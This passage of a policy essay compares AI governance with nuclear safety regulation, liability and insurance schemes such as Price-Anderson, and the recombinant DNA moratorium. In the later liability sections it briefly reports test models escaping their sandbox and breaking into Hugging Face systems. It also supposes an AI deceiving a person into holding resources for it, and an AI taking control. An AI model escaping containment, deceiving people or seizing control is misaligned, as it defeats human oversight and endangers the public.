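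Engineers call this common-cause failure, and the NRC's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018) reports that it contributes significantly to the failure of safety systems. When a component fails, plant owners often test a matching one to show that the problem was isolated. NRC analysts do not accept a successful test as proof, because the bad practice that caused the first failure may still cause a second. Such failures are rare and therefore hard to study. *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) describes an international effort to share data on them.

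Regulators therefore don't rely on the numbers alone. Analysts can estimate the chance of core damage fairly well, but estimates of deaths and economic losses are much less certain because they depend on conditions such as the wind. The IAEA group adds that software, safety culture and some kinds of human error are hard to quantify. According to the NRC (1999), regulators can fall back on defence in depth when the uncertainties are too large for a decision. Supporters of safety rules can thus respond to uncertainty without exact probabilities, though someone must still have a rough idea of what the extra layers of protection are meant to stop.

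Regulators also control when a plant may start and whether it may continue. Under the traditional American system, a company needed one permit to build a reactor and another to operate it, and it tested the reactor at low power before running it at full power. Operators must report significant faults, so that a failure at one plant can prompt checks at others. The regulator can shut down an unsafe plant, as the NRC did in 1987 at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room.

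### Too many rules, and the safety case

Adding safety measures does not always make a plant safer. Nichols and Wildavsky (1987), in *Nuclear Power Regulation*, describe how regulators, worried about earthquakes, kept requiring more devices to hold pipes in place. One inspector complained that four such devices had become "4,000 or 5,000". The devices got in the way of inspections and made the pipes more rigid, which increased the strain each time the reactor heated up or cooled down. Another official had to inspect two construction sites with 7,500 workers and said he could not have looked at even 1% of the work.

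Tests can also be dangerous. In 1986, the operators at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, caused the worst accident in the history of nuclear power while testing a source of emergency power. They had switched off several automatic shutdown and cooling systems to run the test.

Nichols and Wildavsky blame much of this on regulators who specify every part and lose sight of the whole plant. British regulators developed an alternative, the safety case, in which the operator has to explain why its plant is safe. After a fire at the Windscale reactor in 1957, Parliament created a licensing system for nuclear plants, and inspectors came to require a written safety case from each operator. Britain extended similar duties to chemical plants after an explosion at Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974. In 1988 a fire destroyed the North Sea oil platform Piper Alpha and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who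 led the public inquiry, recommended safety cases for offshore platforms, and the government made them compulsory in 1992.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It must describe the system and its conditions of use, identify the hazards, and explain how the operator controls them. It must also state its assumptions, so that the operator knows when to revise it. For the plant with two pumps, the operator might claim that a broken pipe would not damage the core. The operator would argue that either pump is enough and that no single event could disable both, and would cite test records and a flood survey as evidence. A regulator who learned that the pumps shared a basement could then reject the step that says no single event could disable both, because one flood might do so.

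Operators can also write a safety case to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed from the start that it was safe, and had missed the fire hazard. AI developers have since begun writing safety cases, and they too will be tempted to use them to justify decisions they have already made.

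### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

At Three Mile Island in 1979, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel led the operators to believe it had closed. They thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment building held, and very little radioactive material reached the public.

American regulators learned a lot from the accident at Three Mile Island. They required better training and control rooms, and plant owners founded an institute to share operating experience. Nichols and Wildavsky report that the NRC also required new plants to withstand a hydrogen fire at least as large as the one at Three Mile Island. According to the IAEA group, the accident confirmed many results of the first theoretical studies of severe accidents and drew attention to human error.

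But the industry could have learned the main lesson from an earlier, less serious incident. In 1977 a similar valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power and escaped serious damage. An engineer at the company that had designed both reactors urged it to send operators new instructions, but the warning had not reached Three Mile Island by the time of the accident. Davis-Besse was the kind of small, survivable error that Wildavsky hoped people would learn from, but the industry did not learn from it in time.

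The owner of the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan had already calculated the hazard that caused it to fail. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off the plant's outside power, and a tsunami roughly 14 meters high then flooded the site, where the defences were designed for a wave of about 6 meters. The water ruined much of the electrical equipment and left only one emergency generator running for six reactors, and three cores melted. This was a common-cause failure, and fifteen years earlier the IAEA group had named flooding as a hazard that could disable several levels of defence at once.

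In 2008 engineers at TEPCO, the owner of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 meters. Managers asked for more study and did not build a higher wall, and TEPCO gave the figure to the regulator only days before the 2011 disaster. Japanese guidelines also exempted designers from planning for a long loss of power, on the assumption that workers would soon restore it.

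At the time of the Fukushima disaster, Japan's nuclear regulator belonged to the same ministry that promoted nuclear power. An independent commission set up by the Japanese parliament concluded in 2012 that the disaster was man-made and that the regulator had served the industry's interests. Japan replaced the regulator with a more independent authority that year and tightened the rules on tsunamis and loss of power.

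Veneau, Ferrier and Barbaud (2017), in *Views on Defence in Depth Implementation*, argue that Fukushima confirmed the merits of defence in depth. They worked for EDF, a French company with a large fleet of reactors, but their argument is reasonable, because the plant lacked higher walls and generators in separate, dry places, which are forms of defence in depth. But the principle is of little use when the regulator cannot make a company pay for it. A supporter of a moratorium could fairly ask why a government too weak to demand a sea wall should be trusted to regulate something more dangerous. The same government might also fail to enforce a halt, but inspectors can usually tell whether a plant is running more easily than whether it is safe.

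Both accidents were regional, so they are weak evidence for regulated continuation when the worst accident could be global.

### Keeping early errors small

Supporters of safety rules reply that developers can keep their first mistakes small. Wildavsky, whom Short quotes with approval, wanted people to "sample the unknown in small doses". According to the IAEA group, the nuclear industry started with small experimental reactors and added safety measures as it built larger ones. Biologists match a laboratory's containment to the danger of the organisms in it. Even Taleb and colleagues favor barriers of this kind.

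The case for continuing is strongest when a small version of a technology has the same faults as a large one. Reactors did not always meet that condition. As American companies planned much bigger plants in the 1960s, regulators realized that a molten core might break through the containment building, which they had treated as the last reliable barrier. Years of running smaller reactors had not revealed the problem, but experts found it by calculation and demanded better emergency cooling.

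Containment also works better for some hazards than for others. Engineers can put a strong building around a reactor, but an organism that escapes from a laboratory may multiply until no one can control it. Even if the original experiment was small, it might be impossible to recover from the first serious mistake.

Developers who scale up in stages must be willing to pause between stages, and a regulator must be able to make them pause if the results are bad or unclear. Such a pause is in effect a short moratorium with conditions for ending it. A supporter of safety rules could accept many of these pauses and still disagree with a supporter of a moratorium about how early the first should come and how much evidence should be required to end it.

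## The case for liability, insurance and compensation

Supporters of liability expect a firm that must pay for its accidents to look for cheap ways to prevent them, including ways no official has thought of. Liability also compensates victims, which regulation or a moratorium does not do.

Liability works well for common accidents. Suppose a delivery company's drivers cause $1 million of damage a year, and a training course costing $200,000 a year would prevent half of it. If the company has to pay for all the damage, it will buy the course, and no regulator needs to know that the course exists. The argument gets weaker as accidents become rarer and larger.

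### When liability works better than regulation

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell names four things that determine whether a society should rely on liability or on regulation:

1. Whether firms or regulators know more about the danger.
2. Whether firms could pay for all the harm they might cause.
3. Whether firms would actually face a lawsuit for the harm.
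4. What each system costs to run.

Firms usually know more than regulators about their own machines and staff, which favors liability. Liability can also be cheaper to run, because courts act only after an accident, while inspectors must also visit plants where nothing is wrong. Regulation is favored when the harm is large or hard to trace, because a small firm cannot pay for the damage from a big explosion, and a firm may never be sued over an illness with several possible causes.

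Shavell thinks the law has mostly divided activities sensibly, leaving ordinary accidents to liability and serious hazards to health and the environment to regulation. His companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), explains why neither method is enough alone. Regulators set the wrong standard for some firms because they don't know how dangerous each one is, and firms under liability take too little care if they might escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. A society usually does best by using regulation to set a minimum standard and liability to give firms a reason to exceed it.

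Frontier AI developers know far more about their models than any agency does, which favors liability. But they can't reliably estimate the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe either, and they could not pay for the damage if one occurred.

### Firms that cannot pay

Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof if it could not pay the damages a court might order. A firm worth $10 billion might have a product with a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion accident. The firm could cut that chance to 0.5% by spending $1 billion on safety.

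| | Society | The firm |
|---|---|---|
| Most it can lose in the accident | $1 trillion | $10 billion |
| Expected loss at a 1% chance | $10 billion | $100 million |
| Expected loss at a 0.5% chance | $5 billion | $50 million |
| Gain from the precaution | $5 billion | $50 million |
| Cost of the precaution | $1 billion | $1 billion |

The precaution would cost the firm $1 billion and bring society $5 billion in benefits, but it would save the firm only $50 million, so the firm does not take it. This can happen even if everyone at the firm is decent and well informed.

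Shavell pointed out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that firms with too few assets to cover the harm they could cause take on too many dangerous projects. An electric utility with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because the most it can lose is $100 million.

He also found that these firms may be more careful under a negligence rule, which makes a firm pay only if it was careless, than under strict liability. The precaution in the table halves the firm's expected bill under strict liability but removes it under negligence, because a careful firm owes nothing. The precaution would pay for itself once the firm had about $200 billion in assets under strict liability, or about $100 billion under negligence. A firm with $10 billion would skip it under either rule. A negligence rule works only if a court can tell which precautions were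 reasonable, which is hard with a new technology.

A firm that cannot pay for the damage it might cause has little reason to buy insurance. Shavell gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage. For full cover, 70% of the premium would go toward covering the $70,000 that this person could not have paid anyway. Supporters of liability therefore often want the law to require insurance.

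Compulsory insurance makes a firm pay for the risk it creates through its premium, provided the insurer can see what the firm is doing. An insurer can check whether a utility has installed a safety device and charge less if it has. Judging how well the utility trains its operators is much harder, so a utility with full cover has less reason to train them.

Legislators who want the activity to continue also have to accept less than full insurance cover. A fair premium for full cover against the $1 trillion accident would be $10 billion, the entire value of the firm. The premium would fall to $5 billion if the firm took the precaution, so a firm that stayed in business would take it. But no insurer could credibly promise to pay $1 trillion, so a law that required full cover would in practice stop the activity.

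### How the United States insures nuclear power

In 1957, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limited companies' liability for nuclear accidents. Congress wanted private companies to build nuclear plants. The companies were confident that no major accident would happen, but they told Congress they would withdraw unless it limited their liability, according to the U.S. Supreme Court in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978).

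The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required nuclear plant owners to buy as much liability insurance as they could get, then about $60 million. The government promised up to $500 million more, and no one was liable for damages beyond that total. Congress later moved most of the burden from taxpayers to the industry. *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2025) gives the latest figures.

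| Source of money | 1957 | 1978 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | $60 million | $140 million | $500 million per site |
| Contributions from all reactor owners after an accident | None | $315 million | About $15 billion |
| Federal government | $500 million | $105 million | No fixed sum |
| Total | $560 million | $560 million | More than $16 billion |

If a reactor accident happened today, the site's insurers would pay the first $500 million in claims. Every reactor owner in the country would then contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, whoever had caused the accident. The 95 reactors in the scheme would bring in up to about $15 billion. If claims were still higher, the owners could owe a further 5%, or about $7.9 million per reactor.

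After that, the owners owe nothing more, and Congress must decide whether to provide further relief. Once payments pass 15% of the fund, a federal court must approve a plan for dividing the money. This protects people whose illnesses appear late, since the first claimants might otherwise use up the fund. Ordinary property and liability policies in the United States exclude nuclear accidents, so a household near a plant depends on this scheme.

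The industry's contributions give each owner a reason to care how its competitors behave, since an accident at a competitor's plant would cost it money. The owners pay only after an accident, so no insurer has to hold the $15 billion in advance.

Critics regard the cap as a subsidy because the owners keep the profits from nuclear power while victims or taxpayers bear any loss above $16 billion. Its value depends on a probability that nobody can observe. A $500 billion accident would leave about $484 billion uncovered. If the chance of such an accident is one in a million per reactor each year, the cap is worth about $480,000 per reactor each year. If the chance is one in 10,000, it is worth about $48 million, more than forty times the average premium of $1.1 million for a site with one reactor.

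*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a blueprint for AI insurance from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), defends the Price-Anderson scheme. It credits the scheme with giving private insurers the confidence to cover nuclear power, and reports that the government has made a modest profit from it. That profit does not show that the government charged enough, because anyone who insures against a very rare disaster will make money in almost every year, even if they charge far too little.

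### Duke Power and the limit on liability

Duke Power was building nuclear plants in North and South Carolina when 40 people who lived nearby, an environmental group and a labor union challenged the $560 million cap on liability for a nuclear accident. A federal District Court ruled for them, finding that the cap bore no rational relation to the possible losses, encouraged carelessness, and gave victims nothing in return for losing the right to sue for more.

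The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision. Chief Justice Warren Burger treated the cap as ordinary economic regulation, which judges uphold unless Congress has acted arbitrarily or irrationally. He conceded that any figure would be arbitrary in a sense, because nobody could know how bad an accident might be. But he found the limit reasonable because experts thought an accident exceeding it was extremely unlikely, and Congress had promised to take whatever action it "deemed necessary" if one happened.

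Burger also thought that victims got something in return. They had a guaranteed fund and, after a major accident, did not have to prove that anyone was at fault. Without the Act, they would have had to race each other to court, and the first to win might have used up everything the utility owned.

He is convincing about compensation, because a right to unlimited damages from a bankrupt utility is worth less than a share of a real fund. His answer on carelessness is weaker as a defence of liability, because it relies mostly on the government's strict licensing process. He added that the utility would also suffer heavy losses in an accident. That is true, but in a large accident those losses would be a small part of the total.

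The case also shows that full liability can have nearly the same effect as a moratorium. To decide whether the neighbors could sue, the courts had to determine whether the cap had anything to do with their exposure to the plants. They accepted that Duke would probably not have finished the plants without the cap.

### What nuclear accidents have cost

The accident at Three Mile Island came the following year. Insurers had $140 million available and began advancing living expenses to evacuated families as soon as the governor of Pennsylvania advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. They also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. The last lawsuit ended in 2003. The insurers paid about $71 million in all, including legal costs, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

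The liability insurance for Three Mile Island was about twice what the accident required. But the containment building had held, and the owners of other reactors never had to contribute. The accident was therefore a good test of how fast the system could pay, but it didn't test the cap on liability. It also exposed a gap in the funding for cleaning up the plant itself. Regulators worried that an owner might be unable to afford the work, and they now require at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each site.

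Japanese law made the operator of a nuclear plant strictly liable without limit but required financial cover of only ¥120 billion per site, about $1.5 billion at the time of the Fukushima disaster. Private insurers had excluded earthquakes and tsunamis, so the government had to provide even that sum. TEPCO has since paid more than ¥10 trillion in compensation, over 80 times the required cover. It could do so only because the government set up a fund to keep it solvent. TEPCO and other nuclear companies are supposed to repay the money over many years. The whole American fund of about $16 billion would have fallen far short of those payments.

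Fukushima does not support the claim that liability makes firms careful. TEPCO faced unlimited liability when its managers put off building a higher sea wall. Its inability to pay in full cannot be the only explanation for the delay, because it was a huge company with a great deal to lose. Managers may ignore a danger that will probably not materialize while they are in charge, however much their company would have to pay.

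*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) concludes from the history of nuclear accidents that when claims exceed what private firms can pay, only governments can reliably compensate everyone. Victims at Fukushima received far more than the insurance would have provided, but the public had to put up the money first.

### The nuclear model for AI

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), by Cristian Trout, proposes a similar system for developers of frontier AI. It would apply to events in which an AI system causes catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer would be strictly liable and no one else would be liable, so if an AI system caused a failure at a power company, victims would claim against the developer, not the power company. Damages would be capped, and developers would have to carry insurance.

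Trout would hold the developer liable because it is usually the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. Under strict liability, the developer would lose most of its defences but could still argue that victims had caused the harm or failed to limit their losses. India's courts go further for some hazardous industries, imposing absolute liability with no exceptions.

Trout argues that a liability cap need not encourage carelessness, because bankruptcy already limits what a developer can lose. If the law sets the cap well above what the developer owns and requires insurance up to that level, the developer is effectively responsible for more harm than it would be without a cap. He doubts that a cap far above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and thinks it would mainly make them reduce their activity.

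For the firm in the earlier example, full insurance up to $200 billion would cost about $2 billion at a 1% chance of an accident and $1 billion at 0.5%. The saving would just repay the $1 billion precaution, as long as the insurer could tell that the risk had halved. A supporter of a moratorium might add that developers doing less is no drawback if their work could end in catastrophe.

Insurance also corrects for developers' optimism. The developer that moves fastest may be the one that most underestimates the danger, an effect economists call the winner's curse. An insurer that doesn't share this optimism will charge the developer now for a danger it might otherwise have ignored because any damages would be due far in the future.

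The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, presents a tougher model bill in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). The bill would make developers strictly liable if a frontier model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, caused at least $1 billion in property damage, or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. The totals could come from one event or from any 12-month period. The bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and capable of causing such harm. It exempts businesses and universities that only use them.

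These rules would help victims, who could hardly prove carelessness when the evidence is inside the developer's own laboratory. If several developers had contributed to a model, victims could collect the full amount from any of them, so they could still be compensated if a small firm had modified a large firm's model and could not pay. Developers could not use contracts to shift liability to their customers. A developer that published its model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run or alter it, would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

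But the bill's key provisions include neither a cap nor a duty to insure, so a developer could still owe far more than it had. Shavell's result about negligence is also relevant, because a strictly liable firm can't avoid damages by being careful, and if it can't pay them either, it has less reason to take care. The bill applies only after a catastrophe, whereas Trout's version would also cover near misses.

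### Insurers are pulling back

Compulsory insurance requires insurers willing to sell it, but *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) describes insurers pulling back from covering AI. CSIS, a Washington think tank, published the study, and Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI systems, paid for it.

By 2026 more than 60 American insurers had applied to exclude AI from standard business policies, and state regulators had approved more than 80% of the requests reported that April. One insurer's wording excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover even if it was falsely accused of using AI. Many older policies still cover AI because nobody thought to exclude it.

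*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) starts from the actuary Baruch Berliner's 1982 criteria for whether a risk can be insured. They include whether losses occur at random, how large the largest loss could be, and how much more the customer knows than the insurer. AI does badly on the last two. A fire insurer relies on the houses it covers not all burning on the same day, but if 10,000 companies use the same AI model, one fault could hurt all of them at once.

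Insurers also don't know what a typical AI accident costs. CSIS compares an Air Canada chatbot error that cost 812 Canadian dollars with a $1.5 billion copyright settlement by the developer Anthropic. Specialist insurers offer AI cover, but usually for no more than $25 million to $50 million per customer.

Liability insurance is far from disciplining a frontier developer. According to press reports, OpenAI had secured cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, less than a six-hundredth of the $200 billion in Trout's discussion of the cap. If the firm in the earlier example were fully insured up to $300 million, taking the $1 billion precaution would save it only $1.5 million in premiums.

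The insurance market may grow. CSIS reports that the insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect the worries about AI to prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies pay some AI claims and specialist products are appearing. They may be right about chatbots that give bad advice, but we could infer little about catastrophes from that.

### Would insurers make AI safer?

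Trout returned to the subject in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), arguing that insurers can act as private regulators. He did the research before joining AIUC, which sells AI insurance, but published it afterwards. He argues that an insurer facing a few enormous losses cannot rely on past claims or on spreading the risk, so it has to study how accidents happen, inspect its customers and insist on precautions.

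Nuclear power is his best evidence. In the 1970s insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 years of reactor operation, which proved much closer than a government study's estimate of once in 20,000 years. American nuclear insurers also inspect plants, and one of them requires its members to join the institute that plant owners founded after Three Mile Island. That institute once helped get a utility's senior executives removed after they ignored its warnings.

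Serious safety incidents at American plants have since fallen to less than a tenth of their former rate, and Trout gives insurers part of the credit. But regulators tightened the rules over the same period, so the two effects are hard to separate.

Insurance against computer attacks is a less favorable example. The legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the technology policy scholar Josephine Wolff, whose work CSIS summarizes, found that insurers competed on price and breadth of coverage and did little to make customers improve their security. By reimbursing ransoms, insurers may also have helped finance the attackers. Trout responds that these insurers have recently begun to scan their customers' systems continuously and require basic protections.

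He would avoid price competition by having AI developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Members would pay for one another's accidents, so each would want the others to be careful, much as reactor owners do. A mutual would also be more independent than the in-house insurers that large technology firms already use, which have little power over their parent companies. But it would have very few members, all racing each other and all likely to suffer from the same disaster.

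### Bonds and a government backstop

If insurers lack the money, investors might supply it. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), by Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil, proposes catastrophe bonds for AI, like those that already cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors would put money into a company set up to hold it, and the AI developer would pay them a high yearly return. If a defined catastrophe happened, some or all of the money would go toward the losses. Otherwise the investors would eventually get it back.

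Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% a year and add four to six times that amount to compensate investors for the uncertainty, so a developer would pay 10% to 14% a year of the sum covered. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, they could support $350 million to $500 million of cover. With government requirements and growing confidence, the market might reach $3 billion to $5 billion.

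Each developer's payments would rise or fall with an independent index of its safety practices. This is a good idea on a small scale, but a developer that pays $10 million a year can save at most $10 million a year by being careful, which gives it little reason to adopt an expensive precaution or delay a profitable model. The 2% figure is an assumption. Reti and Weil suggest that if the bonds failed to sell, it might mean that investors consider the danger greater than developers or regulators do.

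Somebody also has to define the catastrophe that triggers payment. Investors could pay after a court awarded damages, which would be slow, or as soon as some measurable event occurred, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a certain amount of resources. One reader asked Reti and Weil how such a test would treat an AI system that tricked a person into holding the resources for it. Another objected that after the worst catastrophes there would be no courts and no industry.

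A government could cover losses above what insurers and investors can pay. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop modeled on the Price-Anderson Act but introduce it in stages. Developers and insurers would bear the first losses, the whole industry would fund a second layer, and the government would cover losses beyond both. Under one industry proposal, the first layer would be about $500 million and the second in the low tens of billions. The government would first collect reports of AI incidents, because it needs them to set sensible amounts.

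The law would also have to define in advance which events count and who certifies them. CSIS cites the drug company Merck, which fought its insurers for years over whether a 2017 cyberattack was an act of war, with about $1.4 billion at stake.

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) defends the comparison with nuclear power, stressing that it means civilian power stations and not weapons, but accepts that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem less clear. CSIS sees a more practical difference. The United States has about a hundred reactors, all in known places and under one regulator, while a frontier model may be running inside thousands of businesses with no common regulator. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* would also adapt Price-Anderson, with particular attention to medicine and driverless vehicles, where accidents are easier to recognize.

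Developers that expect a rescue may take more risks, so the backstop could reduce safety even if it never paid out and, as CSIS says, cost nothing. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls this effect charity hazard. It would arise in frontier AI only if a catastrophe were large enough to bring an emergency response and the industry seemed too important to the economy or national security to let fail. Both conditions are plausible. Many developers may already expect a free rescue, so a backstop that charged them in advance for the protection could reduce the problem.

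### Harm that no payment can reach

Compensation does little for the dead and can't reach people who never discover what harmed them. Societies accept these limits for cars and factories. But a catastrophe that killed everyone would make compensation impossible, because there would be no one to receive money, no firm to pay it and no court to order the payment. So would an AI system that took control and left people alive but unable to enforce any law.

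The people who run the firm would die too, which gives them some reason to be careful. But they would weigh their own deaths against their own gains, while almost all of the loss would fall on others.

To deal with harms too large for anyone to pay for, Weil has proposed letting courts award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's actual loss, when a smaller harm reveals the danger of a much larger one. Suppose an AI model helps somebody make a dangerous virus, and the outbreak ends after a few people fall ill. The developer would owe those people ordinary damages, and a jury would add punitive damages for the pandemic that the same failure might have caused.

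If one such failure in 1,000 led to a $1 trillion catastrophe, the right addition to damages would be about $1 billion per failure, which a firm worth $10 billion could pay. If one in 20 did, the addition would be $50 billion, and the firm would again be judgment-proof. Weil's proposal therefore works best when near misses greatly outnumber disasters, and it does not work at all if the first serious failure is the catastrophe.

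Trout criticizes the idea in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024). American courts have never used punitive damages in this way, and doing so might violate the Constitution's guarantee of due process. Juries would also have to guess how closely a small harm was connected to a huge one, and developers might find it more worthwhile to spend money on good lawyers than on safety.

Weil's additional damages would be hard to set in practice. In July 2026, for example, models that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability escaped their sealed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CSIS reports that the break-in and similar incidents that summer did no substantial harm, so ordinary damages would be small. To set the additional damages, a jury would need to know what share of such escapes would end in catastrophe, which nobody knows.

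Trout would make developers pay before anything goes wrong. The government would charge a fee, based on the estimated danger, each time a developer trained a sufficiently powerful model. In the earlier example, the fee would be $10 billion at a 1% chance of the $1 trillion accident and $5 billion at 0.5%. A firm that spent $1 billion to halve the risk would save $5 billion in fees, so its interest would match society's. The government would spend the money on safety research, adding more to projects that many developers had chosen to fund.

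The estimates would come from a regular survey of experts, including the developers. To encourage honesty, Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which respondents give their own answer and predict what others will say. The method rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. Developers would still want to understate the danger, so the government could ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee.

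This is the best answer that supporters of liability have to the problem of extinction, because it doesn't require anyone to survive and pay. It is really a tax, though, and the government needs a probability to set it. A survey can reveal what experts honestly believe, but the experts may not know the probability either. If their estimates ranged from one in a million to one in ten, the average would depend mostly on which experts the government surveyed.

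Pricing the risk of extinction is also difficult. American agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million. At that rate, the deaths of eight billion people would cost $80 quadrillion, and a one-in-a-million chance of causing them would carry a fee of $80 billion. Few developers could pay that for each new model. Until they could show that the danger was smaller, the fee would stop them as effectively as a moratorium, though a government might owe them compensation for a moratorium. A government that wanted development to continue would have to set a lower figure, and there is no obvious way to choose it.

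Reti and Weil offer a more modest defence. They expect that the precautions investors reward will also make extinction less likely. Better security and testing would probably help prevent both extinction and smaller disasters. But an investor who has put up $500 million loses the same amount whether an accident costs $500 million or kills everyone. If a precaution prevents only extinction, the investor has no financial reason to pay for it.

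Supporters of liability don't generally claim that it is enough on its own. Trout says that insurance cannot fully substitute for regulation and hopes that insurers' research will help officials write better rules. When a firm and its insurers could pay for the harm, liability gives the firm a reason to be careful and compensates victims. Officials would still have to decide whether to allow a technology whose worst outcome would cost more than anyone could pay.

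## What past moratoria achieved

A moratorium is worthwhile only if people obey it, learn something useful while it lasts, and end it once the reason for it is gone. The best evidence on whether people do these things comes from biology, where scientists and governments have halted research several times since 1974 for fear of starting an epidemic.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from one organism to DNA from another, producing recombinant DNA. They usually put it into *E. coli*, a bacterium that copies the foreign DNA every time it divides. Some strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut and exchange genes with other bacteria, so a dangerous gene might spread from a laboratory worker to the public.

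Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumors in rodents into *E. coli*, but dropped the idea after colleagues objected. Two years later other scientists were asking for the materials to do much the same thing, and Berg recalled in Time's *Doomsday* that he "was really shocked."

By then he was chairing a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, whose eleven members published a letter in the journal *Science* that July. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

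- Type 1: giving bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, when those strains did not already have it. This included new combinations of resistance to useful antibiotics.
- Type 2: joining DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria.

"Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules" (1974) asked only that scientists carefully weigh plans to join ordinary animal DNA to bacterial DNA. Most genetic research could continue as before.

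The deferral was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to oversee experiments on the hazards and write guidelines, and it called for an international conference early the next year. The members admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that scientists might have to abandon some worthwhile work. Few later moratoria have had both a narrow scope and a plan for ending as clear as this one.

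Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so this means only that nobody has found a violation. The claim is still believable because few laboratories had mastered the technique, they depended on one another for materials, and a scientist who cheated could not have published the results without revealing the violation. In Britain, the Medical Research Council, a government funder, told its own scientists to comply.

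The conference met at Asilomar, in California, from 24 to 27 February 1975. About 150 scientists attended, along with some lawyers and journalists. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to end the moratorium without putting rules in its place. Others wanted rules but could not agree on how dangerous the various experiments were. Sydney Brenner, a British biologist, helped break the deadlock by promoting the use of bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The lawyers also made an impression on the scientists by warning them that a laboratory might face ruinous lawsuits if somebody fell ill.

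On the last day of the Asilomar conference, the participants agreed, with a few dissents, that most recombinant DNA research could resume under precautions matched to the danger. *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), published in June, set out the terms. Scientists still had to postpone a few experiments, such as those using DNA from highly dangerous microbes or genes for toxins.

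The halt lasted seven months and produced almost no new data on the hazards, because few people could study them without doing the experiments. But it gave scientists a reason to meet and agree on precautions, and the deadline probably helped.

### Containment in place of a halt

NIH issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976. They were binding on institutions that took NIH money, and so on most academic biologists in the United States, but private companies were free to ignore them. The guidelines prohibited some experiments, including any deliberate release of recombinant organisms into the environment, and set four levels of physical containment for the rest.

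| Level | What the laboratory needed |
|---|---|
| P1 | An ordinary laboratory and standard good practice |
| P2 | Limited access, and precautions against creating airborne droplets |
| P3 | Lower air pressure than outside, so that air flows inward, and ventilated safety cabinets |
| P4 | An isolated area with airlocks, showers and sealed cabinets |

The guidelines also graded the bacteria. EK1 meant K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that had largely lost the ability to live in the human gut. An EK2 strain had further defects that left no more than one cell in 100 million able to maintain the foreign DNA outside the laboratory. EK3 was an EK2 strain whose weakness researchers had confirmed in tests on animals or people.

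A liter of dense culture contains about a trillion bacteria. If someone spilled a liter of a weakened EK2 strain, roughly 10,000 cells could still pass on the foreign DNA, so weakened strains did not replace secure rooms. A biologist copying random pieces of mouse DNA needed both a P3 laboratory and an EK2 strain. The same work with monkey DNA required either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3, because a virus hidden in monkey DNA was more likely to infect people.

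This was defence in depth, but it was open to common-cause failure, because a careless worker might use the wrong strain in a badly run laboratory.

Participants at Asilomar had expected an EK2 strain within weeks, but Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, needed more than a year to build one, and NIH certified it only in December 1976. Experiments that required EK2 had to wait until then, so the rules prolonged the halt well beyond Asilomar for some biologists.

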